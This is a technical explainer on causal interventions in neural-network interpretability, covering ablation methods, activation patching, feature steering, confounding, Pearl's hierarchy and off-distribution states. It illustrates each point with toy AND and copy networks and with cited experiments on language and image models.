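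0.4(1 − a)² + 0.1a²,

which is smallest at a = 0.8, where it equals 0.08.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, which removes information the network needed, and spoofing, which introduces false information. Spoofing may make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. They define a total ablation as one whose replacement value is independent of the input. All total ablations delete the same information, so if one does more damage than another, the excess must be due to spoofing. None can do less damage than the best constant, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from constants. By this reasoning, at most 0.08 of the 0.4 for zero ablation is due to deletion, and at least 0.32 is due to spoofing. The draw given B is not a total ablation, because B carries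 information about the input.

The best constant still depends on the input distribution. If all four inputs of the AND network have probability 0.25, the best constant drops from 0.8 to 0.5, because B no longer predicts A. So the value 0.8 contains information about how the inputs are distributed, though not about any single input. When researchers fit constants for hundreds of components at once, some of the network's remaining performance may come from information about the task contained in those constants.

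### How the choice changes conclusions in real models

Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small using a standard test, indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". For each attention head and each MLP block (the layers between the attention layers), they measured how far ablation moved the model's predictions from the original ones. For the median component, ablation with the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as using the mean. If their account of spoofing is right, most of the damage measured by the older methods does not come from losing the component's information.

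The choice of ablation method also affects judgements about circuits, which are small sets of components and connections thought to carry out a task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. An earlier team had found a circuit for this task by hand, and Li and Janson searched for better ones automatically. With the best constants, the search found a circuit of the same size with only 29 per cent lower loss, so the hand-made circuit looked close to optimal. With mean, resample or matched-prompt ablation, the hand-made circuit looked poor, because the search found circuits with fewer connections and 84 to 85 per cent lower loss.

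In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation did to maintain good performance. The paper's explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later components that do matter. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, however, mean ablation often barely separated one group of heads from another. How well a method ranks components can also depend on the kind of ablation used to test it. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based ranking methods did well when the test swapped in values from other runs, but much less well when it set the components to zero.

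Some conclusions stay the same when the forced value changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a circuit found for one task matters more to that task than circuits found for other tasks do. They set every component of a circuit S to zero, written do(S ← 0), in five language models on six tasks. With one method of finding circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. With another method, the gap was 5.4 points. They repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

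The damage may also have little to do with what the component computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers. Mean ablation adds a vector to the network's internal state, equal to the mean minus the current value. For comparison, they added the same vector at the same place with its entries shuffled, which kept its size but broke its relation to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, mean ablation of a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The difference in accuracy between real and shuffled ablation, averaged over blocks, had a 90 per cent interval of −0.044 to +0.016 points.

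The same test did show differences in another image model, DeiT-Small, where the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one in a single layer. Ablating a single MambaVision block does so little damage that there is less room for a difference. When Kousar and Zia scaled the differences in accuracy by the damage, the smallest MambaVision model's was similar to that of Swin-T, a third image model, but still far below DeiT-Small's. Shuffling can also do damage of its own. In DeiT-Small's first layer it lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation, perhaps because it moved large values into entries that are normally small.

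Kousar and Zia also compared mean ablation with resampling. MambaVision's 12 blocks ranked almost identically under the two methods (a rank correlation of 0.96), but resampling did significantly more damage in seven blocks and significantly less in none. They expected this, because the difference between two independent draws is about √2 times as large as the difference between one draw and the mean. The same ratio holds in the AND network, where the mean squared change in A is 0.25 under mean ablation and 0.5 under resampling, so the root-mean-square change is √2 times as large under resampling.

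Activation patching takes its replacement value from another run, which makes it a nested counterfactual, and its results depend on how researchers set up the two runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. In both, they ran the model on a normal prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stored its activations. They then ran it on the corrupted prompt and restored one component at a time to its stored value, to see which ones brought back the answer "Paris". One method added random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", and the other replaced those words with "Colosseum".

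With noise, restoring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL had a clear peak of influence around layer 16, which almost disappeared with replaced words. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings as well as removing the fact. On the "John and Mary" task, certain heads normally give the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention, but under noise they give it 0.26, close to the 0.21 they give the other name. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible, though they do not claim that the results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacing words gave the sharper peak.

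Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring probabilities can hide components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads on the "John and Mary" task. After they corrupted the prompt by swapping the names, the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Their detection threshold was almost as large, and they missed one of the heads. They found both when they used the difference between the model's scores for the two names, which has no lower limit.

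Replacing words in the prompt also limits which components patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden reveals components that respond to the difference between the two people. It will not reveal components that recognise a political leader or prepare to name a country, because these do the same thing on both prompts, even though zeroing them might well change the answer.

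### Forcing a feature

A feature is a direction or subspace of activation space, so forcing one means changing part of a vector. Let h be the vector of activations at a layer and d a vector of length 1 that points along the feature. The feature's value is then d·h, the length of h along d. Researchers use three main edits:

- Adding a vector, often called steering: h becomes h + εd, which raises the feature's value by ε in every run.
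- Clamping a coordinate: h becomes h + (c − d·h)d, which sets the feature's value to c in every run.
- Swapping a subspace: h becomes h + P(h′ − h), where h′ comes from another run and the matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace.

Steering, which adds a vector to the activation, can have a very different effect from clamping. In the AND network, let h = (A, B) and let d point along A. Clamping A to 1 gives a mean output of 0.5. Adding 1 to A gives Y = A + B, which has a mean of 1 and reaches 2 on the input (1,1). Steering adds the same vector every time, but it is an input-dependent setting because the resulting value of A still varies with the input, whereas clamping fixes it.

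*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes the corresponding edits for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. If a latent has value z and decoder direction d, zeroing it subtracts zd from the activation, and setting it to a mean value r adds (r − z)d. The size of the edit therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and zeroing changes nothing where the latent was already inactive. Guo and colleagues leave the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place, so the edit changes nothing else in the activation. However, the directions of different latents overlap, so re-encoding the edited activation may change the values of several latents.

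Running every edit on every latent takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effect from the output's gradient. They multiply the edit Δ(h) by the gradient of the output F and average over prompts, which gives E[Δ(h)·∇F(h)]. This needs only one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients) per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared the estimate with real ablations of single latents in four model-autoencoder pairs. The estimate had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where the ablation had any effect.

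A gradient describes only very small changes, so using it to estimate the result of forcing an activation to a value can give the wrong effect. In the AND network, the sum A + B − 1 is exactly 0 on the input (0,1), and standard software treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0. The gradient estimate of the effect of do(A=1) is therefore 0 on every input, but do(A=1) actually raises Y from 0 to 1 on (0,1) and raises the mean output from 0.4 to 0.5.

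### Many activation vectors share one feature value

Setting a single activation to a value is unambiguous, but setting a feature to a value is not, because many activation vectors give the feature that value. Suppose the feature of interest in the AND network is the difference A − B, which is 0 when the two units agree. All of the following edits force it to 0 in every run:

| Edit | Mean of Y |
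|---|---|
| Set both units to 0 | 0 |
| Move both units to their average | 0.4 |
| Set A to the value of B | 0.5 |
| Set both units to 1 | 1 |

The expression do(A − B = 0) is ambiguous unless we specify what happens to the rest of the vector. The clamping formula leaves everything orthogonal to d unchanged, which here means keeping A + B fixed and gives 0.4. This is a convention that doesn't follow from the feature's definition. The ambiguity doesn't affect the output if the output depends on the activations only through the feature being forced. For example, Y depends only on A + B, so forcing that sum to 2 gives Y = 1 whatever the individual values of A and B.

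The causal inference researchers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described the same problem in 2004, using the example of cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of a harmful kind, LDL, and a protective kind, HDL. A diet that raises the total through LDL affects heart disease differently from one that raises it by the same amount through HDL, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease. Features found inside networks may often have this problem, because a feature that is easy to read from the activations need not be the quantity that later layers use.

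Jørgensen and colleagues describe a related difficulty in deciding when a real action counts as an intervention on a variable. Suppose that A causes B in a model, so the model predicts that forcing B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged. If someone's action sets B to 5 but also changes A, a defender of the model can reply that the action interfered with A too, so it was not an intervention on B alone. But if an action counts as forcing B only when it leaves A's distribution unchanged, the prediction cannot fail, even if B actually causes A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this seemingly natural reading of "intervention", every model that fits the observational distribution also passes as a correct model of interventions. They also prove that no reading avoids this circularity while meeting a set of intuitive requirements.

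Overwriting a single activation avoids the problem because the code defines the action regardless of the result. The problem can return with features. If a researcher tries several ways of setting a feature and accepts as genuine only those that have the expected effect, the experiment cannot count against the claim about the feature. The researcher can prevent this by stating the exact edit in advance, including what it does to the rest of the vector.

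### How many runs an estimate takes

An interventional quantity such as P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) is an average over runs, so ordinary statistics apply once the intervention is fixed. Asiaee gives a sample size that works for any score between 0 and 1. To estimate the mean score to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to use

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, that is 738 runs. An error of at most 0.01 takes 18,445. When comparing two interventions, it usually helps to run both on the same inputs, because the differences between inputs then largely cancel out.

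The formula is valid only if the researcher chooses n in advance. Researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when the evidence looks strong enough, which makes errors more likely than the formula allows. Asiaee's method replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, which has one interval for each n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in the sequence contains the true mean, so the researcher can check the results at any time and stop for any reason. In the simplest version, the intervals are wider than the formula's. After 738 runs the margin is about 0.11 instead of 0.05, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 4,200 runs.

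A second version needs fewer runs when the scores vary little. It places imaginary bets against each possible value of the mean and rules a value out once the winnings reach 1/δ times the original stake. Asiaee used both versions on a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small for the "John and Mary" task, to confirm that restoring the circuit recovers at least 90 per cent of the model's normal behaviour. The betting version needed 102 runs, compared with 1,875 for the simple version.

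In a check with 500 repetitions per setting, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. Asiaee describes this as at or above the intended level. That would be true if the intended level were 90 per cent, but 93 per cent is slightly below the 95 per cent level that the main experiments use.

Searching through many components requires more runs, since some will look important by chance. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of components. Keeping the error to at most 0.05 for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at once, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 1,732 runs per head, or about 250,000 in total.

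Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure, which would bias a plain average of the results. Asiaee corrects for this by giving each result a weight equal to the intervention's intended probability divided by the probability with which the researcher chose it. The estimate then still applies to the original mix of interventions.

These guarantees apply only to the chosen score, input distribution and mix of interventions. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a classifier of handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer, then swapped the values of randomly chosen units between images in both the original and the simplified network. The two networks gave the same answer 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent of the time when that chance was 50 per cent.

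## Why recordings do not predict the effect of forcing

In the AND network, Y is 1 in 80 per cent of the runs in which A happens to be 1, but in only 50 per cent of runs when somebody forces A to 1. Y equals B whenever A is 1, so both figures depend on how often B is 1. Most of the runs in which A happens to be 1 come from the input (1,1), so seeing A = 1 is evidence that B is also 1, and B is 1 in 80 per cent of these runs. Forcing A to 1 gives no evidence about B because it keeps every input, so B is still 1 in half of the runs.

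Statisticians call this confounding. A and Y vary together partly because they have a common cause, here the correlated input bits. Confounding is hard to avoid in a trained network because all the hidden units compute their values from the same input. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a layer that predicts refusal only because an earlier layer encodes some other concept, which affects both the later layer's activations and the refusal.

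Confounding can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug that doctors prescribe mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only people with natural resistance to the disease develop. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet only 25 per cent would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The recorded survival rates are misleading because the drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest, and doctors give it mostly to resistant ones.

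### Adjusting for the other unit

Recordings can still give the right answer in the AND network. The method is to compare runs that have the same value of B, then weight the results by how common each value of B is overall:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_b P(y | a, b) P(b).

For A = 1 this gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct. The ordinary conditional probability has the same form but uses the weights P(b | a), which gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. Every term on the right-hand side of the formula is observational, so a researcher who knows that Y is computed only from A and B can calculate the effect of forcing A without intervening on the network. Pearl calls this back-door adjustment because it blocks the paths that lead into A from its causes.

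The formula works only if the variables in the adjustment block all of those paths, and if every value of b that occurs sometimes occurs together with a. The second requirement rules out adjusting for the input itself, the obvious choice, because a deterministic network always produces the same activation from the same input. For example, no recorded run on the input (0,1) has A equal to 1. A medical researcher, by contrast, can adjust for age because patients of the same age receive different treatments.

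Adjustment therefore has to use other hidden activations, and even then there may be few runs to compare. The AND network's estimate relies on the input (1,0), which has probability 0.1. If its probability were 0.001, 1,000 runs would include about one with that input. In a real layer with thousands of continuous activations, no two runs are likely to match on all units but one, so the researcher would have to estimate the missing comparisons with a statistical model.

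### When the deciding state never occurs

In the copy network, adjustment fails however many runs one records. Both hidden units equal the input bit X, so the recordings contain only two states, A = B = 0 and A = B = 1. Suppose that X is 1 half of the time and that Y equals X in every recorded run. Four output rules fit these recordings perfectly:

| Output rule | Recorded states (A, B, Y) | Share of runs with Y = 1 under do(A=0) | Share of runs with Y = 1 under do(A=1) |
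|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A | (0,0,0), (1,1,1) | 0 | 1 |
| Y = B | (0,0,0), (1,1,1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y = A or B | (0,0,0), (1,1,1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y = A and B | (0,0,0), (1,1,1) | 0 | 0.5 |

The adjustment formula predicts the effect of do(A=0) partly from how often Y is 1 when A is 0 and B is 1. That state never occurs, so the formula divides by zero. Collecting more runs would not help, because they would contain only the same two states.

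Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues generalise this count in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). If m input combinations for a model's on–off mechanisms are missing from the data, 2ᵐ sets of mechanisms fit the data equally well. Here m is 2, which gives the four rules. More sampling eventually fills in any combination that has positive probability, but never those with probability zero. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that every method that uses only recordings has a worst-case error of at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit. In the copy network, the share of runs with Y = 1 under do(A=0) could be 0 or 0.5, so any single estimate is off by at least 0.25 for one of the rules.

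They also demonstrated the problem in image classifiers. Each image showed three handwritten digits. The first digit determined which of the other two to look at, and the correct label was 1 if that digit was 5 or more. In the training images, large digits were always reddish and small ones greenish. Classifiers trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when they changed a single digit's colour or size, the classifiers disagreed with the shape-based label 26 per cent of the time, because the classifiers had learned to go by colour. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, the figure fell to 3 per cent. These edits changed the image rather than an activation, but the cause is the same, because the data lacked the combinations that distinguish a rule based on colour from one based on shape.

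A modest number of interventions can show how a network responds to forcing. Khanzadeh and colleagues repeatedly chose an edit for which the remaining candidate models made different predictions, observed the network's response, and discarded the candidates that had predicted it wrongly. An average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to guarantee correct predictions for every permitted edit up to a set size, provided that the true mechanism was among the candidates. In three networks built to violate this condition, forcing a certain internal unit had no effect, but every candidate predicted that it would. The procedure tests only edits for which the candidates' predictions differ, so it didn't check this shared prediction. At a larger permitted edit size, 97 per cent of the runs that allowed such forcing ended in a false guarantee. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69 per cent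 of these false guarantees.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues say that a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy "collapses" to a lower one, relative to a given causal model, if every model that matches the given model at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. If the interventional level collapsed to the observational level, recordings alone would determine the effect of every intervention. The researchers prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, no level collapses to a lower one.

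"Almost any" means that the exceptions have measure zero, or zero volume, in the space of all models. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over that space has probability 0 of being an exception. Exceptions still exist, just as a line contains infinitely many points but has no area. One example from the paper is a deterministic model in which X is a coin flip and Y copies X, where observational and interventional facts together determine all the counterfactual ones. A trained network is also deterministic, and it is not a random draw from the space of causal models, so a result about almost all models need not hold for a given network.

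For the step from recordings to interventions, however, the theorem holds for every model, not just almost every model. Bareinboim and colleagues show that each model has a rival with the same observational distribution but different interventional ones. If the model's variables depend on one another, the rival has a single outside cause that sets each variable separately. A rival to the AND network would pick one of the four rows in the network's table and write that row's values into A, B and Y. Its recordings would be identical to the AND network's. But A would have no influence on Y, so forcing A to 1 would leave the probability that Y = 1 at 0.4, whereas in the AND network it would be 0.5. If the variables are independent, the rival contains a hidden influence of one variable on another. In one example, X and Y look like two independent fair coin flips in the recordings, but forcing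 X to 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.5 to 0.75.

Anyone who knows how the AND network is wired can rule out its rival, because Y is computed from A and B and not from some hidden outside cause. That knowledge allowed adjustment to recover 0.5. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not make causal inference impossible, and much of the field consists of combining data with partial knowledge of the causal graph. In the copy network, though, knowing that Y may depend on both A and B does not eliminate any of the four rules. A researcher needs either an intervention or the weights to choose among them.

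A researcher who has the network's weights can compute the effect of any intervention. The theorem therefore constrains only people who base their conclusions on recordings alone, whether or not they have the weights. An example is someone who trains a sparse autoencoder on stored activations and then describes what its features do to the output.

A more powerful learning method does not help. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues define a class of causal models built from neural networks and prove that it can represent the observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions of any structural causal model. They also prove that fitting such a model to observational data alone almost never determines what happens under intervention. Even if Luo and colleagues' diffusion model perfectly matched the distribution of a Llama layer's recorded activations, it would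 not predict the effect of forcing without information about how the network computes.

### What determinism does to tests of independence

When researchers do not know a causal graph, they often try to infer its arrows from patterns of independence in the data. A rule called d-separation identifies which variables a graph makes independent given the values of others. In the chain A → B → C, for example, A and C are independent given B. Working backwards from data to a graph requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that every independence in the data reflects a separation in the graph. Under this assumption, two variables have no arrow between them if they are independent given the values of some others.

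Deterministic networks can violate faithfulness, because an activation is constant given its causes, and a constant is independent of everything. In the AND network, A is constant given X1, so A and Y are independent given X1. A test that assumes faithfulness would delete the arrow from A to Y, even though forcing A changes Y. In the copy network, any two of A, B and Y are constant given the third. The test would delete every arrow among the three, leaving a graph in which they are independent, even though they are always equal. So no graph over these three variables is faithful.

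A deterministic network can still have a faithful graph over its activations. If one records only A, B and Y in the AND network, no two of them are independent, whether or not the third is fixed, so a graph that connects all three is faithful. But that graph is misleading, because it connects A and B directly and the network does not. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post in a series on neural circuits, makes the broader claim that determinism rules out any faithful graph over network activations, which is too strong. It suggests factored space models as an alternative, in which independence depends on which underlying factors each variable is a function of.

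Researchers don't need these tests for a network's own units, because they already know how the units are connected. The tests matter more for features and concepts, whose causal graph researchers may want to learn from recordings.

### When conditioning and forcing agree

There is an important case in which recordings do predict the effect of forcing. Suppose a set S of activations cuts every path from the input to the output, so that no information can reach Y without passing through S. Then, for every state s in the support,

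P(y | S = s) = P(y | do(S = s)).

We can prove this by tracing the computation of Y backwards. Every route ends at a member of S or at a constant such as a bias, because a route that reached the input without passing through S would be an uncut path. So Y = g(S) in every run, for some fixed function g. In the recorded runs where S = s, the output is g(s). Forcing S to s overwrites the members of S but leaves the functions between S and Y unchanged, so the output is again g(s), whatever the input. Both distributions therefore put all their probability on g(s). If the later layers also use random noise, the two distributions are still equal as long as the noise is independent of S.

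In the AND network, A and B together form such a cut. The output is 0 whenever A = 1 and B = 0, whether those values arise naturally or through forcing. A alone is not a cut, because information from X2 reaches Y through B. The single feature A + B is a cut, because Y depends on the hidden units only through that sum. Conditioning on a value of the sum therefore gives the same output as forcing it.

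This also explains why adjusting for B worked. Forcing A leaves the distribution of B unchanged, and the recordings show how Y behaves for each pair of values of A and B, so one can average over B. In the copy network, A and B also cut every path, but do(A=0) puts half of the runs into the state A = 0, B = 1, which is outside the support of the observational distribution.

In a transformer, a cut through a middle layer has to include the activations at every token position, because later attention layers can move information from any earlier position to the one that produces the output. A probe on a single position usually reads much less. The activations are also continuous, so a given state of the whole layer may occur only once in the recordings. In practice, the result therefore guarantees only that putting back a complete recorded state reproduces its recorded output. It does not cover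 changing one part of the state while keeping the rest fixed, which is the case interpretability researchers usually want to understand.

### Decoding a property and removing it

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of how much decodability and causal use differ in trained models. They trained probes to read six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's final layer, then removed each property and measured how well BERT could still predict words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy without any deletion was about 94 per cent.

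| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
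| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries well above chance, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing fine-grained parts of speech, which probes identified only slightly more accurately, nearly destroyed it. Much of that damage came from the number of directions removed, since deleting 585 random directions lowered accuracy to 56.5 per cent. For grammatical relations, the procedure deleted 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, so the result is weak evidence about that property in particular.

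Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the damage from removal, though six cases are too few to rule out a substantial correlation. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. These results are for words that BERT could see. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, both slightly more than the random control did.

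Every path to the word prediction passes through the final-layer vector, but recordings still could not have given the same answers as forcing, because almost certainly no sentence produces the edited vectors.

### The best detector is not the best lever

More recent experiments compare directions that detect a concept with directions that change the output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They built a continuous family of directions,

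w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, Σ measures how much activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the mean difference itself. Smaller values give directions that separate the two groups better by avoiding noisy parts of activation space.

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that most affects later layers when forced. For example, let one activation be h₁ = c + n and another be h₂ = n, where c is 1 if the concept is present and n is unrelated noise. The best detector is h₁ − h₂, which recovers c exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). The mean difference is (1, 0). If later layers read only h₁, a step of length 1 along the mean difference raises h₁ by 1, while the same step along the best detector raises it by only 0.71. If later layers compute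 h₁ − h₂ instead, the step along the best detector has the larger effect. We cannot tell from recordings of h₁ and h₂ which of these the later layers do.

Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions on truthfulness, using the TruthfulQA question set, and on sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. Because a stronger push changes more, they adjusted the strength of each direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the six combinations of model and concept. When they repeated the test at ten depths in each model, the best steering directions lay at least as close to the mean difference as the best probes did in 59 of the 60 cases. The exact position of the best steering direction was less consistent. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends was 27 to 56 per cent more effective than the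 mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. They computed the directions from a formula, so the results may differ for probes trained in the usual way.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that predict a numerical quantity. In a small transformer, ordinary least-squares probes decoded the quantity but failed when the experimenters intervened along their directions, even when the data included every possible input. Ridge regression, which penalises large probe weights, gave directions that mostly worked, but only after the experimenters used interventions to choose the penalty's strength.

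A probe may also combine information the model uses with information it does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how strongly a probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answers were to them. Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the answers substantially more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on. Probes can therefore help find causes, but their accuracy does not show which of the information they use affects the model's answers.

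Recordings also do not show where in the network to intervene. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe on the full activation vector could tell the tasks apart perfectly at every layer, but intervening had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to the direction of the intervention narrowed the search only to layers 0 to 15. A probe can also predict well without leading to a reliable intervention. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) started from a probe that predicted correctness and tried seven ways of steering a model towards correct answers. None consistently improved its success on new questions, though the tests were small.

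### Features that respond and features that produce

The same gap appears in sparse autoencoders, where researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. Both use the 20 tokens that score highest when the model's output layer is applied directly to the feature's decoder direction. The input score, which is observational, is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, which is interventional, they amplified the feature while running the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the 20 tokens rose, with an adjustment for rank.

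The sample was 6,800 features, 100 chosen at random from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most had a high input score or a high output score, and almost none of the other. High input scores were common in the first half of each model and high output scores in the last third. One feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but amplifying it had no useful effect, and with enough amplification the model began repeating "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluently about hair.

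Arad and colleagues then steered the models with these features and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each short text. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size did no better than the full set. Some gain was likely, because the output score and the measure of success both concern the same list of tokens.

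Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published results for sparse autoencoders on AxBench, an independent steering benchmark. Part of that improvement comes from differences in the test setup. Compared with their own unfiltered features, their best filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The filter requires an intervention, with one forward pass per feature. Arad and colleagues concluded that input activations were poor predictors of which features would steer well.

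Even when a feature changes the output, its label may not describe the change. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied features that activated most strongly on disclaimers in which a chatbot mentions that it is an AI. Strengthening such a feature made a small Qwen model write in a contemplative voice and a small Gemma model write as "we".

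## Forced states that no input produces

Overwriting an activation can put a network into a state that no input from the input distribution would produce. Researchers call such states off-support, off-manifold or out-of-distribution, and they disagree about whether a network's response to one explains anything about its normal behaviour. These terms don't always distinguish between three situations, all of which occur in the two small networks.

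| Intervention | Resulting state | Share of unaltered runs | Share of forced runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND network, A forced to 0.5 | A = 0.5, B = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Copy network, A forced to 0 | A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND network, A forced to 1 | A = 1, B = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The top row shows the AND network, where A is always 0 or 1, so mean ablation gives the output unit a value it never otherwise receives. In the copy network, A = 0 and B = 1 each occur in half of the runs but never in the same run, so a histogram of each unit would not reveal the problem.

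The state in the bottom row does occur naturally, and the network outputs Y = 0 whether or not A is forced. Forcing A to 1 only raises the state's share of runs with A = 1 from 20 to 50 per cent, which is the difference between conditioning and forcing explained earlier.

Whether a state is possible depends on which variables it includes. If it includes the input, every intervention that changes an activation produces an impossible state, because a deterministic network computes only one value of each activation from a given input. In the AND network, for example, X1 = 0 never produces A = 1. This mismatch with the input doesn't matter there, since the output unit depends only on A and B. The relevant state is the set of activations that the later computation uses, which in a transformer is usually a whole layer at every token position.

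Whether any input can produce a state also depends on which inputs are allowed. Bleher defines a network's "neural manifold" as the set of hidden activation vectors that real-valued inputs could produce, however improbable those inputs are. In the AND network, an input of X1 = 0.5 would give A = 0.5, so that value is on the manifold but outside the support. In the copy network, no real-valued input gives A = 0 and B = 1, so that state is off the manifold.

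### How far common interventions move activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined how often interventions produce unnatural activations, which they call divergent. They began with a proof about activation patching, in which a researcher replaces some coordinates of one natural activation vector with those of another. The result is guaranteed to be natural only if the set of natural vectors contains every combination of the values that the individual coordinates take. The four hidden states of the AND network meet this condition, but the two states of the copy network do not, because mixing (0,0) with (1,1) can give (0,1). A disc of radius r also fails, because combining the edge points (r,0) and (0,r) can give (r,r), which lies outside the disc.

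They then measured divergence in language models for three methods:

- Adding the difference between the mean activations in two conditions, in Llama 3 8B Instruct.
- Replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, in the same model.
- Swapping a subspace found by a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), in a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

DAS uses gradient descent to find a subspace in which swapping activations between runs changes the network's output as a simple causal model of the task predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

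Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with natural ones that had the values the intervention was meant to produce. They mainly used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between natural samples. The researchers point out that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

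The earth mover's distance between forced and natural states can be positive even when every forced state is natural. In the AND network, for example, the distance between the hidden states under do(A=1) and the natural states with A = 1 is 0.3. In the copy network, the corresponding distance for do(A=0) is 0.5, and half of the forced states are impossible. Grant and colleagues also computed the distance from each altered activation to its nearest natural neighbour, which distinguishes the two cases. It is always 0 in the AND network and is 1 in half of the copy network's forced runs.

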